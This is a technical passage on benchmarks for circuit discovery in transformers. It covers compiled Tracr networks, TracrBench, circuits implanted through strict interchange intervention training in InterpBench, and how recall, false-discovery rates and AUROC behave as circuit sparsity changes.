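The `frac_prevs` network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. In a version with 8 dimensions, the input direction for "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions. The directions for "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, which makes sense because the task doesn't require distinguishing them. The directions for the positions overlapped, as the theory of superposition predicts for features that never occur together. Each token has only one position, so overlapping position directions rarely interfere. The direction for `is_x` also partly overlapped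 with the one for the input token "x", which carries nearly the same information.

A second experiment, on a program that sorts numbers, went less well. For each number, the program counts how many numbers in the list are no larger, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. A second head then moves the number there. After compression the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The difference came from the variable for the target position, which the compiler had stored as a one-hot vector and the compressed network seemed to store as a single number.

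This is a problem for benchmarks, because the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly. A reference circuit that lists only heads and MLP blocks might still be correct after compression, but a description of what they pass to one another would not be. The compression also doesn't change the arrangement of components. Gupta and colleagues point out that components that were entirely zero before compression are still there afterwards.

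### TracrBench

Testing a discovery method properly takes many networks, and RASP programs are slow to write by hand. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write them. They collected 121 simple algorithms, mostly by asking language models for ideas and picking the suitable ones. They then gave GPT-4 a description of each algorithm, an example of its input and output, an explanation of RASP and parts of Tracr's source code.

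A program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. Its output matches that of a handwritten Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that Tracr would translate incorrectly.
4. It compiles into weights without errors.
5. The resulting transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

The final dataset contains 121 programs and their compiled transformers. GPT-4 got 49 of the programs right, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72. Most programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

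Thurnherr and Scheurer then used 20 programs as examples in the prompt and the remaining 101 to compare language models. A newer version of GPT-4 did best, solving 57 with up to five attempts at each, and most of those it solved were short. The same model could write 96% of the algorithms in Python, so the difficulty was in RASP rather than the algorithms. They tested early-2024 models and expected the problem to fade as models improved.

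The five checks show that the network computes the right function on the sampled inputs. We know how it does so only from the compiler, which is why the third check matters.

### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and its variables never overlap. On `frac_prevs`, Gupta and colleagues found a KL divergence of 6.87 between the weight distributions of an ordinarily trained network and a Tracr network. The divergence was only 0.16 between the ordinarily trained network and one they had trained to follow the Tracr circuit.

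Similar weights do not guarantee similar mechanisms, so comparing how ACDC behaves on each kind of network is more relevant to benchmarks than comparing weights. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on each kind with a range of thresholds, ablated whatever it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the accuracies of ordinarily trained networks was 0.57 for Tracr networks and 0.80 for networks trained to follow the Tracr circuits. ACDC therefore seems to behave somewhat differently on compiled networks, although five tasks is a small sample.

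A circuit discovery method also has few chances to make a false discovery in a compiled network, which usually has only one or two heads per layer. Components outside the circuit may do nothing, like the first and last layers of the `frac_prevs` network, and a method can reject them because their output is always zero. In a language model, components outside a circuit perform other tasks, so a low false-discovery rate on compiled networks is weak evidence that a method could reject those components.

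Some differences between compiled and trained transformers come from RASP itself. A RASP selector either marks a position or doesn't, whereas a trained head can spread its attention unevenly. RASP programs return definite values, while a language model returns probabilities, and many of the model's components only make certain words slightly more or less likely. Tracr's networks also lack layer normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales the residual stream before each block reads it.

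Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that compiled networks are still a fair test because a method that works on trained networks should also work on these simpler ones. Failure on compiled networks therefore counts against a method, though success doesn't guarantee that it will work on trained networks. They advise researchers not to develop methods on the dataset, since such methods could depend on its peculiarities. Lindner and colleagues also treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, but they add that a method might rely on some property of trained networks that compiled ones lack. In that case, a failure would not be conclusive, and researchers would have to find out why the method failed.

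### Newer compilers and datasets

Later compilers have mostly extended what programs can do. In Tracr, a lookup table for a function of *N* variables with *K* values each can need $K^N$ hidden units, which is ten billion for ten variables with ten values each. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) instead stores a list of rules that specify when a variable should change, so it needs units only for the rules. Its programs can also loop, because every layer has the same weights. But ALTA keeps Tracr's one-hot variables, all-or-nothing attention and lack of layer normalisation, so its networks don't look much more like trained ones, even though they can run bigger programs.

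*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) goes further by compiling a language that can express any computation. However, it requires a modified transformer with discrete attention and no MLP blocks, which resembles the networks people want to interpret even less. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) removes the restriction to all-or-nothing attention by using a version of RASP with softmax, but it turns ordinarily trained transformers into programs instead of compiling programs into transformers.

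The compiler that Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, describes comes closest to modern architectures. Current language models normalise the residual stream, often have no bias terms in their MLP blocks and encode positions by rotating the queries and keys. Tracr's construction assumes none of this. Normalisation is especially awkward because it multiplies every variable by a factor that the compiler cannot know in advance and that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah's solution is to store a fixed reference value *r* alongside each variable *x*. If normalisation multiplies both by λ, then

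$$\frac{\lambda x}{\lambda r} = \frac{x}{r}$$

and the compiled MLP blocks compute this ratio, which does not depend on λ. The compiler adds its circuits to existing language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, in new dimensions of the residual stream. That solves the problem of architecture, but not of sparsity or superposition. An arithmetic circuit in the smaller model has at most 1.33 million nonzero weights, and its variables still have dimensions of their own. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, avoid hand-set weights by training GPT-2 Large to reproduce the internal variables of Tracr programs.

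The newest datasets likewise use compiled networks as blueprints for training. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then trained 100 networks to follow each program, all with an accuracy of at least 96%. The networks behave almost identically but have different known mechanisms, so they are useful for testing methods meant to compare networks by mechanism rather than behaviour.

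Not every compiled program is a good blueprint for training a network. Gupta and colleagues had already trained networks on 59 of the TracrBench programs. To add more, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training procedure to 30 candidates in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, but only 8 of the resulting networks reproduced their compiled programs well enough to keep.

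## How can training install a chosen circuit?

Researchers know the mechanism of a compiled network, but its weights are unlike those produced by ordinary training, which leaves the mechanism unknown. They can partly combine a known mechanism with natural weights by training a network with gradient descent and penalising it whenever its components stop playing their assigned roles. They have to assign those roles before training. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) fine-tuned language models until a behaviour needed far fewer edges, but the procedure determined which edges survived, so the result offers no independent answer for grading a discovery method.

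### Swapping activations between inputs

The penalty relies on interchange interventions. To perform one, researchers run a network on one input, the base, but replace one of the network's activations with the value it takes on another input, the source. Resampling ablation uses the same operation to test whether the output changes. Here researchers also have a hypothesis about what the activation represents, so they can predict what the output should be after the replacement.

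Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and has to decide whether both are true. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

and answers "true" if *y* is positive. It is right on all four possible inputs: *y* is 0.05 for (1, 1) and −0.45 or lower for the others.

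The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the first input, $h_2$ stores the second, and the output is true if both stored values are true. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing the base's first stored value with the source's should make both stored values true, and therefore the output true. In the network, however, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.5, so *y* is −0.05 and the output is false. The input (1, 1) gets over the threshold only because of the two weights of 0.05, which contribute nothing after the swap. Ordinary testing could not have revealed this, because no input produces 0.45 and 0.5 together.

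There are 32 possible swaps (four bases, four sources and two stored values), and the network gives the predicted answer on 26 of them. Its interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 81.25%, even though its ordinary accuracy is 100%.

### Interchange intervention training

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, trains the network to pass this test. It requires a high-level model *H*, which is a program or diagram with named variables, and a mapping Π from each variable *V* to the components of the network *N* that should carry it. Training repeatedly picks a base *b*, a source *s* and a variable, makes the same swap in both models, and reduces the difference between their outputs:

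$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

Here IntInv(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*) is the output of *H* on the base *b* when *V* is set to the value it takes on the source *s*. Training changes only the network's weights. The gradient also flows back through the swapped activation into the source run, so training corrects both the weights that produce the activation and those that use it.

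In the example, one update on the failed swap raises the weight of 0.45 to 0.5012 and the weight of 0.5 to 0.5512, and changes the constant from −1 to −0.9488. Together with small changes to the output weights, these changes raise *y* to about 0.13, and the network now gives the predicted answer on all 32 swaps. The loss is still above zero. The two weights of 0.05 remain, and $h_1$ still depends slightly on the second input, though never enough to change an answer. An interchange intervention accuracy of 100% is therefore a weaker result than a loss of zero.

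Geiger and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero for all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that swapping a mapped component always has the effect that the high-level model predicts. They wanted networks that generalise better, rather than benchmarks. One of their tasks was to use the top-left of four handwritten digits to decide which of the other three to report.

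### Components outside the mapping

IIT swaps only the components that the mapping includes, so the rest of the network can do anything that doesn't disturb those swaps. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-node network that should compute 3*x* + 2, in which only one node belongs to the intended circuit.

Suppose the mapped node outputs 3*x* + 2, the other two output *x* and −*x*, and the network adds all three. The answer is always right because the extra terms cancel. The network also passes every IIT test. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping the mapped node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, the correct output for the source. But swapping the node that outputs *x* gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, so this node affects the output even though it isn't in the reference circuit. A discovery method that correctly reported this node would be marked down for it.

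Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which they call the strictness loss. It swaps a component *U* that the mapping leaves out, and requires the output to remain correct for the base:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, U)\Big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer for *b*. In the example, the swap that gave 8 instead of 5 has a squared error of 9, so training would push the two unmapped nodes to stop varying with *x*. The full method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), combines three losses:

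| Loss | What training swaps | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Components mapped to a variable | The high-level model's output after the same swap |
| Strictness | Components outside the mapping | The correct answer for the base |
| Behaviour | Nothing | The correct answer for the input |

In the original procedure, the optimiser updates the network's parameters after each loss in turn, so every batch leads to three updates. The IIT and behaviour losses have a weight of 1. The strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 1 in 15 of the 16 main networks, and 10 in the remaining one, which computes `frac_prevs`. In a test on four tasks, a strictness weight of about 0.5 worked best. Lower values let components outside the circuit interfere with the output, while higher ones made the network follow the intended circuit less closely.

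For later networks, Gupta and colleagues added the three losses together and made a single update per batch. This made training more stable because the optimiser no longer alternated between three targets. They also changed the strictness loss to swap a random set of outside components together, including each with a probability of 50%, instead of swapping one at a time. With single swaps, two outside components could learn to compensate for each other, so that swapping either one alone would have no effect.

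### Building InterpBench

InterpBench is the collection of networks that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. They describe it as 86 transformers, of which 85 follow compiled RASP programs and one performs a simplified version of the IOI task. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. The released collection seems to differ slightly, since Tan and colleagues count 84 RASP-based networks and two IOI networks.

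For each program, the compiled Tracr network is the high-level model. The new network has the same number of layers, and each MLP block in the Tracr network maps to the new network's MLP block in the same layer. Gupta and colleagues gave the new networks up to four heads per layer, more than Tracr usually needs, and mapped each Tracr head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The remaining heads are not part of the circuit, so the benchmark can test whether a method wrongly includes them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) shows one of the networks for `frac_prevs`. Counting from 0, the MLP block in layer 0 marks each "x", and head 2 in layer 1 calculates the running fraction.

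Each network trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, usually for one to eight hours on a single graphics card. The 16 main networks trained until they reached 100% on a separate validation set for both interchange intervention accuracy and its strict counterpart, the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. The networks added later reached between about 99.6% and 100% on both measures.

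The high-level model need not be a RASP program. For the IOI network, it is a simplified circuit with three steps. One head finds the position of the repeated name, another marks that name as the one to avoid, and a third raises the scores of all the other names. The network has six layers with four heads each, and each step maps to a whole layer instead of a single head. The reference circuit is therefore coarser, because the training doesn't determine what each head within a layer does. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, researchers trained another IOI network of the same size. They had to search for suitable loss weights, and the final training run took 70 hours on one H100, a much faster card.

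Most InterpBench circuits are tiny. Khan and colleagues count 163 components in the 84 RASP-based circuits, an average of 1.94 per circuit, and the largest has 10. Only 43 of these components are attention heads. Many of the programs, such as the one that adds 1 to every number, work on each position separately, so they need no attention.

The collection also has fewer distinct tests than networks. Tan and colleagues kept only 35 of the 84 networks. They left out one as defective and another 48 because their circuits, in the form InterpBench uses for scoring, were identical to those of eight networks they kept. A method that handles one of the duplicated circuits well will probably do well on all its copies, so an average over the whole collection gives a few simple circuits a lot of weight.

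Training can also fail, as it did for most of the 30 further programs that Tan and colleagues tried. Gupta and colleagues found that results after a fixed amount of training varied widely between random seeds on some tasks and barely on others. Failed networks don't harm a benchmark if someone checks for them and removes them, but the remaining programs may be the easiest to train.

### Checking the trained networks

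Gupta and colleagues checked whether the intended circuits were in place by measuring the effect of every node, which is the share of base and source pairs for which swapping the node makes the network's output wrong. For tasks with numerical answers, they counted a change of 0.05 or more as wrong. Nodes in the circuit should usually have a large effect, and nodes outside it should have none.

Tracr networks passed this test, as expected, but networks trained with IIT alone did not. Their interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, yet nodes outside the circuit often had large effects. The strictness loss fixed this. In 12 of the 16 main SIIT networks, no node outside the circuit had a measurable effect, and the largest effect in the other four was 0.09, in the `frac_prevs` network. In 11 of the 16, every node inside the circuit had an effect of 1.00. A second measure, based on how far a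 swap moves the output probabilities from the correct answer, also separated nodes inside the circuit from those outside it in SIIT networks, but mostly did not in IIT networks.

One slightly awkward result is that at least one node *inside* the circuit has an effect of 0.00 in the SIIT network whose task is to return its input unchanged. This is the circuit counterpart of an equivalent mutant, a code change that doesn't alter a program's behavior.

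For comparison, Gupta and colleagues measured the same effects in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The average effect was 0.028 for nodes in the circuit and 0.009 for nodes outside it, and some nodes outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These figures exclude the first MLP block, which has an effect of 0.999 but was not covered by the original study. In InterpBench's IOI network, the effects are at least 0.48 inside the circuit and at most 0.001 outside it. The implanted circuit is therefore much more clearly separated from the rest of its network than the natural one, and is probably much easier to find.

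### What the guarantee covers

These checks support only the claim that, on inputs like those in training, replacing the value of a component outside the circuit with its value on another such input almost never changes the answer. Benchmark users often need a stronger claim.

The claim does not cover unusual inputs. A component outside the circuit might respond to sequences that never occurred in training, and the strictness loss would not have penalised that response. A discovery method that uses unusual corrupted prompts could then detect real effects that the benchmark would count as false discoveries.

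The type of ablation matters even more. The strictness loss stops outside components from changing the answer when their activations vary, but they can still contribute a constant. Suppose the network for 3*x* + 2 computes 3*x* in the mapped node and a constant 2 in another. The network passes every IIT and strictness test, because the second node is 2 on every input and swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. But setting that node to zero makes every answer too low by 2.

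When Gupta and colleagues replaced single nodes with their averages, the results were as good as with swapping. When they set nodes to zero instead, half of the 16 networks had nodes outside the circuit with some effect. In the worst case, a network that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, half of the nodes outside the circuit had an effect of at least 0.75, and zeroing one of them made every answer wrong. In a network that detects spam, zeroing nodes in the circuit changed no answers, while zeroing one outside it changed 10%.

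Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may be "not entirely true", or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already believe. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. A component with a constant output plays no part in how the answer depends on the input, but the network may still need it to answer correctly. In a benchmark, the reference circuit therefore suits methods that use resampling, which was also used to make the networks, but may be unfair to methods that use zero ablation.

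A more serious problem appears when all the outside nodes are ablated together, as they are when researchers measure faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues did this with averages and recorded how often the networks still gave the right answer:

| Network | Accuracy with only the circuit intact |
|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 0% |
| Bracket comparison | 52.5% |
| Lowest of the 14 classification networks | 63.2% |
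| Highest of the 14 classification networks | 100% |

Seven of the 14 classification networks fell below 90%. The result for `frac_prevs` is partly due to the strict tolerance of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy rises to 84%, but that tolerance is loose for answers between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can push a network into states it would never normally reach, which also happens in ordinary networks. Another possible cause is that the strictness loss for these 16 networks involved swapping only one outside node at a time, so it didn't test combinations. Either way, a faithfulness test with mean ablation would give some of these implanted circuits a poor score, even though they are the reference.

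The circuit is also known only to a limited level of detail. The mapping treats each attention head as a unit, so a network can carry out a step through the head's queries and keys, its values, or some mixture. Gupta and colleagues therefore merge the three into one node before scoring. Training also swaps the outputs of whole components and never intervenes on a single edge, so it enforces the compiled program's list of correct edges only indirectly, through the effects of the components at either end.

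### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs a single task, so the components outside its circuit serve no other function, unlike those in a language model. Gupta and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest implanting many circuits in each network.

Researchers continuing their work in 2024 tried this with four small tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates from a sequence, and removing every token that has appeared before. They first trained each circuit into its own network to check that a transformer could learn it. Then they combined several high-level models into one and used SIIT to train a network to implement the combined model. A token at the start of each input identifies the task, and the mapping reserves an attention head for reading it. The circuits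 use separate heads but share MLP blocks.

Interchange interventions are harder to define in such a network. If the base is a string of brackets and the source is a string of letters, a swap can give the bracket task a letter that its high-level model has no rule for. The researchers replaced each such token with a random one from the right task's vocabulary. Training can then continue, but some of the targets are partly arbitrary.

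The researchers aimed to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in language models. They released the trained networks but did not check whether such neurons had formed. Tasks that share an MLP block may not share neurons, because a block has many neurons and training could give each task its own. A network like this is still a harder test for circuit discovery, because a method looking for the bracket circuit has to reject heads that affect the output on other inputs as well as idle heads.

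Sun and Toneva extended the technique by varying the architecture as well as the weights, so that one mechanism appears in many forms. They trained 100 networks for each of six programs and compared the networks' internal activations, using a score that is high when two groups of networks are hard to tell apart. Networks that followed the same program scored high. The four programs that sort the list first had an average score of 0.43 with one another, compared with 0.01 between them and the two that count. This is independent evidence that the training changes how a network computes its answer and not only what it answers.

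Khan and colleagues used the RASP programs to add labels for what each component does, such as marking certain tokens or combining two values. These labels make it possible to grade explanations of a circuit as well as its location. They gave the circuits to agents built on four language models, and the best agent chose the correct label from five options for 79% of the components.

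## How are recall and false-discovery rate calculated?

Once researchers know which edges of a network belong to a circuit, they can grade a discovery method by counting the edges it gets right and wrong. The same result can score very well on one measure and very badly on another, mainly because a circuit is usually a tiny part of its network.

### Counting edges

Conmy and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a classification problem, in which a method sorts every edge into "in the circuit" or "not in the circuit". Suppose a network has 400 edges, 20 of them in the implanted circuit, and a method reports 25 edges, of which 15 are correct. This gives four counts:

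| | In the circuit | Outside the circuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 15 true positives | 10 false positives | 25 |
| Not reported | 5 false negatives | 370 true negatives | 375 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Writing TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts, the main measures are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{15}{20} = 75\%$$

$$\text{false-discovery proportion} = \frac{FP}{TP + FP} = \frac{10}{25} = 40\%$$

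$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} = \frac{10}{380} \approx 2.6\%$$

The last two are easy to confuse because both have the same 10 mistakes as the numerator. The false-discovery proportion divides them by the number of reported edges, so it is the share of the discovered circuit that is wrong. The false-positive rate divides them by the number of edges outside the implanted circuit, most of which do not appear in the discovered circuit. Some papers give precision instead, which is 1 minus the false-discovery proportion, or 60% here.

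The false-discovery rate is the expected value, over many results, of the false-discovery proportion in a single result. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* for researchers who test many hypotheses at once. Such researchers usually limited the probability of making even one false discovery, an approach Benjamini and Hochberg considered faulty. The University of Helsinki course notes *HDS 2. False discovery rate* illustrate the trade-off with an example in which over a third of the discoveries were false without correction for the number of tests, but only a third of the real effects were found with the strict Bonferroni correction.

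The notes set the false-discovery proportion to 0 when a method reports nothing, because the formula above would otherwise divide by zero. Recall and false-discovery rate each mean little without the other. A method that always returns an empty circuit has a false-discovery rate of 0 but also a recall of 0, and one that always returns the whole network has a recall of 100% but, in the example, a false-discovery proportion of 95%.

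A benchmark estimates the false-discovery rate by averaging the false-discovery proportions from its networks. Suppose the method in the example reports 5 edges in a second network, all correct. The two proportions are 40% and 0%, so the estimate is 20%. Pooling the edges first gives 10 false edges out of 30, or 33%, because the network with more reported edges counts for more. Both summaries are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a paper should specify which one it uses.

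Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure keeps the false-discovery rate below a level chosen in advance, but it needs a p-value for each hypothesis. Methods such as ACDC (an edge-by-edge search) and EAP (its gradient-based approximation) do not produce p-values for edges. Researchers using these methods therefore cannot set the false-discovery rate in advance, though they can measure it afterwards on a network with an implanted circuit.

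Structural Hamming distance combines both kinds of mistake by counting the edges that someone would have to add or remove to turn the discovered circuit into the reference circuit. In the example, it is 5 + 10 = 15. An empty circuit would have a distance of 20, only 5 more than the method's. The measure treats a missed edge and a false one as equally bad, and it is a count rather than a share, so distances from circuits of different sizes are hard to compare. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it on InterpBench. The paper also splits the errors into a "false-positive rate" and a "false-negative rate", but some of the false-negative rates are above 1, which is impossible for a share. The figures seem to be average numbers of edges per network.

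### The same method in a larger network

GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. Suppose 20 of them form the circuit for some task, and the method has the same recall and false-positive rate as on the small network. It still finds 15 of the 20 circuit edges, but it also wrongly includes 2.6% of the 31,980 edges outside the circuit, or about 840.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the circuit | 20 | 20 |
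| Edges outside the circuit | 380 | 31,980 |
| Correctly reported | 15 | 15 |
| Wrongly reported | 10 | about 840 |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| False-discovery proportion | 40% | 98% |
| Structural Hamming distance | 15 | about 850 |

A list that was mostly right has become one in which about one edge in 57 is right, although neither of the method's two error rates has changed. The general formula is

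$$\text{false-discovery proportion} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + r\pi}$$

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and π is the share of the network's edges that belong to the circuit. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, only the sparsity of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in their version of GPT-2 Small's hand-found IOI circuit, about 3% of the total. For a circuit that large, the same method would have a false-discovery proportion of about 51%.

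To keep the proportion at 40% with a circuit of 20 edges, the method would need a false-positive rate of 0.03% in the large network, 84 times lower than before. This may be achievable, because many edges in a large network may have almost no effect on a given task and so be easy to reject, and a user can raise the threshold and accept a lower recall. ACDC, for example, found 68 edges for the Greater-Than task, none of them false. But a language model also has many components that do related work, and these may be harder to reject than anything in a small network. The calculation does not predict how any particular method will perform, but it shows that a false-discovery rate measured on a small network cannot be applied to a large one without knowing or assuming both the false-positive rate in the large network and how sparse the circuit is there.

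The false-positive rate can also mislead, because easy cases dilute it. If the makers of the small network add idle components with 300 edges that no method would report, the rate falls from 2.6% to 1.5%, even though the discovered circuit is the same and 40% of it is still wrong.

### AUROC and what it leaves out

Most discovery methods have a setting, such as ACDC's threshold, that controls the size of the circuit they return, so recall depends on the value chosen. Researchers therefore try many values and plot recall against the false-positive rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is called the AUROC. If the method gives each edge a score, the AUROC is the probability that a random edge in the true circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for random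 scores.

Both axes of the curve are shares within a group: recall is a share of the circuit's edges, and the false-positive rate is a share of the others. The relative size of the groups therefore has no effect. If the method in the example can only sort edges into reported and unreported, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + r - f}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.75 - 0.026}{2} \approx 0.86$$

in the small network *and* in the large one, where 98% of its discoveries are false.

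A method can have a very high AUROC and still produce a useless list of edges. An AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of the edges outside the circuit rank above a given circuit edge. That is about 4 edges in the small network and 320 in the large one, so the 20 highest-scoring edges in the large network could all be outside the circuit. A precision-recall curve would show this problem, because precision depends on the number of edges outside the circuit.

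AUROC also depends on how researchers join the points when they have tried only a few settings. The value of 0.86 comes from drawing straight lines from the method's single point to the two corners of the plot. Conmy and colleagues instead use what they call pessimistic segments, which hold recall at its earlier value until the next point. This lowers the area for the same result to 0.73. Under this rule, a method that can return only the empty circuit or the whole network has an area of 0 instead of 0.5, so a value below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a method does worse than chance.

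AUROC is still a reasonable way to compare two methods on the same network, which is how Gupta and colleagues use it on InterpBench, but it doesn't measure what share of a discovered circuit is real.

### Scoring nodes or edges

Researchers can also count nodes instead of edges. Some methods, such as subnetwork probing, choose only nodes, and their circuits include every edge between them. These circuits can include false edges even when all the nodes are correct.

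A method's scores can depend on whether nodes or edges are counted. In the compiled `frac_prevs` network, drawn with one node per layer, the circuit has four nodes (the input, one MLP block, one attention layer and the output) joined by four edges. A method that finds exactly those four nodes makes no errors when scored by node. But six edges run between those nodes, and two of them, from the input to the output and from the MLP block to the output, are not in the circuit. If all six edges count as found, the method has an edge recall of 100% and a false-discovery proportion of 33%.

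Scoring edges instead of nodes can change a method's score a great deal. On this program, using a finer graph and resampling ablation, Conmy and colleagues report that subnetwork probing has an AUROC of 0.53 for edges and 0.82 for nodes. They consider node scoring fairer to methods that choose nodes, and edge scoring more appropriate for ACDC. A method can also find every node of a circuit while missing half the connections between them.

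Sparsity also differs between heads and edges. The hand-found IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, or 18%, but only about 3% of its edges. With the same recall and false-positive rate, a method will therefore have a much lower false-discovery proportion for heads than for edges. Because heads are coarser units, this doesn't mean that the method has located the mechanism more precisely.

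Circuits made of coarse units can fail to distinguish one task from another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual neurons in the MLP blocks. The component circuits were mostly the same across examples of a task, but they were also largely the same across unrelated tasks, because the same MLP blocks kept appearing. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. High recall for components may therefore partly reflect a tendency to report the MLP blocks that every task uses. A benchmark network that performs only one task can't reveal this tendency.

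### How many observations is a benchmark?

When estimating uncertainty in recall, it is safer to count networks rather than edges as observations, because the edges in one network are not independent. They come from the same training run and carry out the same algorithm, so whatever makes a method miss one of them (such as tiny gradients or an unsuitable corrupted prompt) will probably make it miss others. Suppose a method finds all 320 edges in sixteen networks with 20 circuit edges each. Counting these as 320 independent successes would overstate the evidence by implying, with 95% confidence, that the method misses fewer than 1% of such edges.

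To do so, researchers have to define failure beforehand, perhaps as a recall below 90%. If the method fails on a share *p* of all networks of this kind, the probability that it passes 16 random ones is $(1-p)^{16}$. The largest *p* that is still compatible with 16 passes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{16} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 17\%$$

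So even if the method passed on all 16 main networks of InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues used for their evaluation, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in six. A single failure would raise that bound to 26%. The method would have to pass on 59 networks without a failure to lower the bound to 5%, and on 299 to lower it to 1%.

The networks also have to be independent of one another. InterpBench has 85 networks based on compiled programs, but Tan and colleagues kept only 35, mainly because so many of the circuits were duplicates. Passing all 35 gives an upper limit of 8.2% on the failure rate, whereas passing all 85 would give 3.5% if they were independent. Either limit applies only to networks like those in the collection, since nobody drew them at random from a population that includes language models.

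Running a method again on the same network doesn't add an observation either. Yin and colleagues ran each of three methods three times on the 16 networks, and on 11 of them the structural Hamming distance did not vary across runs for any method. This shows that the methods gave stable scores on those networks, but not how they would do on a new one.

In language models, by contrast, the result for one network can depend heavily on which prompts the researchers used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. They made 100 datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap), and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. They then compared every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, the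 number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For instance, two circuits of 25 edges that share 15 have an index of 15/35, or 0.43.

The circuits were highly unstable under this test and under nearly every other change tried, such as rewording the prompts, partly because an edge's true effect varies a lot from one prompt to the next. Ablating each edge separately, instead of estimating the effects, showed this variation for IOI in GPT-2 Small. EAP's estimates varied even more relative to their average than the true effects did. A benchmark score should therefore come with separate uncertainties for the choice of prompts and the choice of networks, since using more prompts reduces only the first.

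### Random networks

All the measures so far assume that there is a circuit to find. A null control is a test with no circuit to find, so any edge a method reports is an error. The false-discovery proportion is then 1 if the method reports any edges and 0 if it reports none, so the false-discovery rate is the probability that the method reports at least one edge. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that in this case their rate equals the older measure, the probability of at least one false discovery.

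The false-discovery rate on a null network, where there is nothing to find, is uninformative for many circuit discovery methods. EAP, for example, returns as many edges as the user asks for, so its rate is always 100%. Researchers instead measure how good the returned circuit seems, for example by its faithfulness, and check whether the method does clearly better on the real network than on the null network.

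Conmy and colleagues' scrambled transformer, on which subnetwork probing still had some success, was a control of this kind. They shuffled parts of the attention weights and the constants in the MLP blocks, which destroyed the mechanism but preserved properties such as the average size of each layer's activations. This control is therefore harder to pass than one with an obviously different network.

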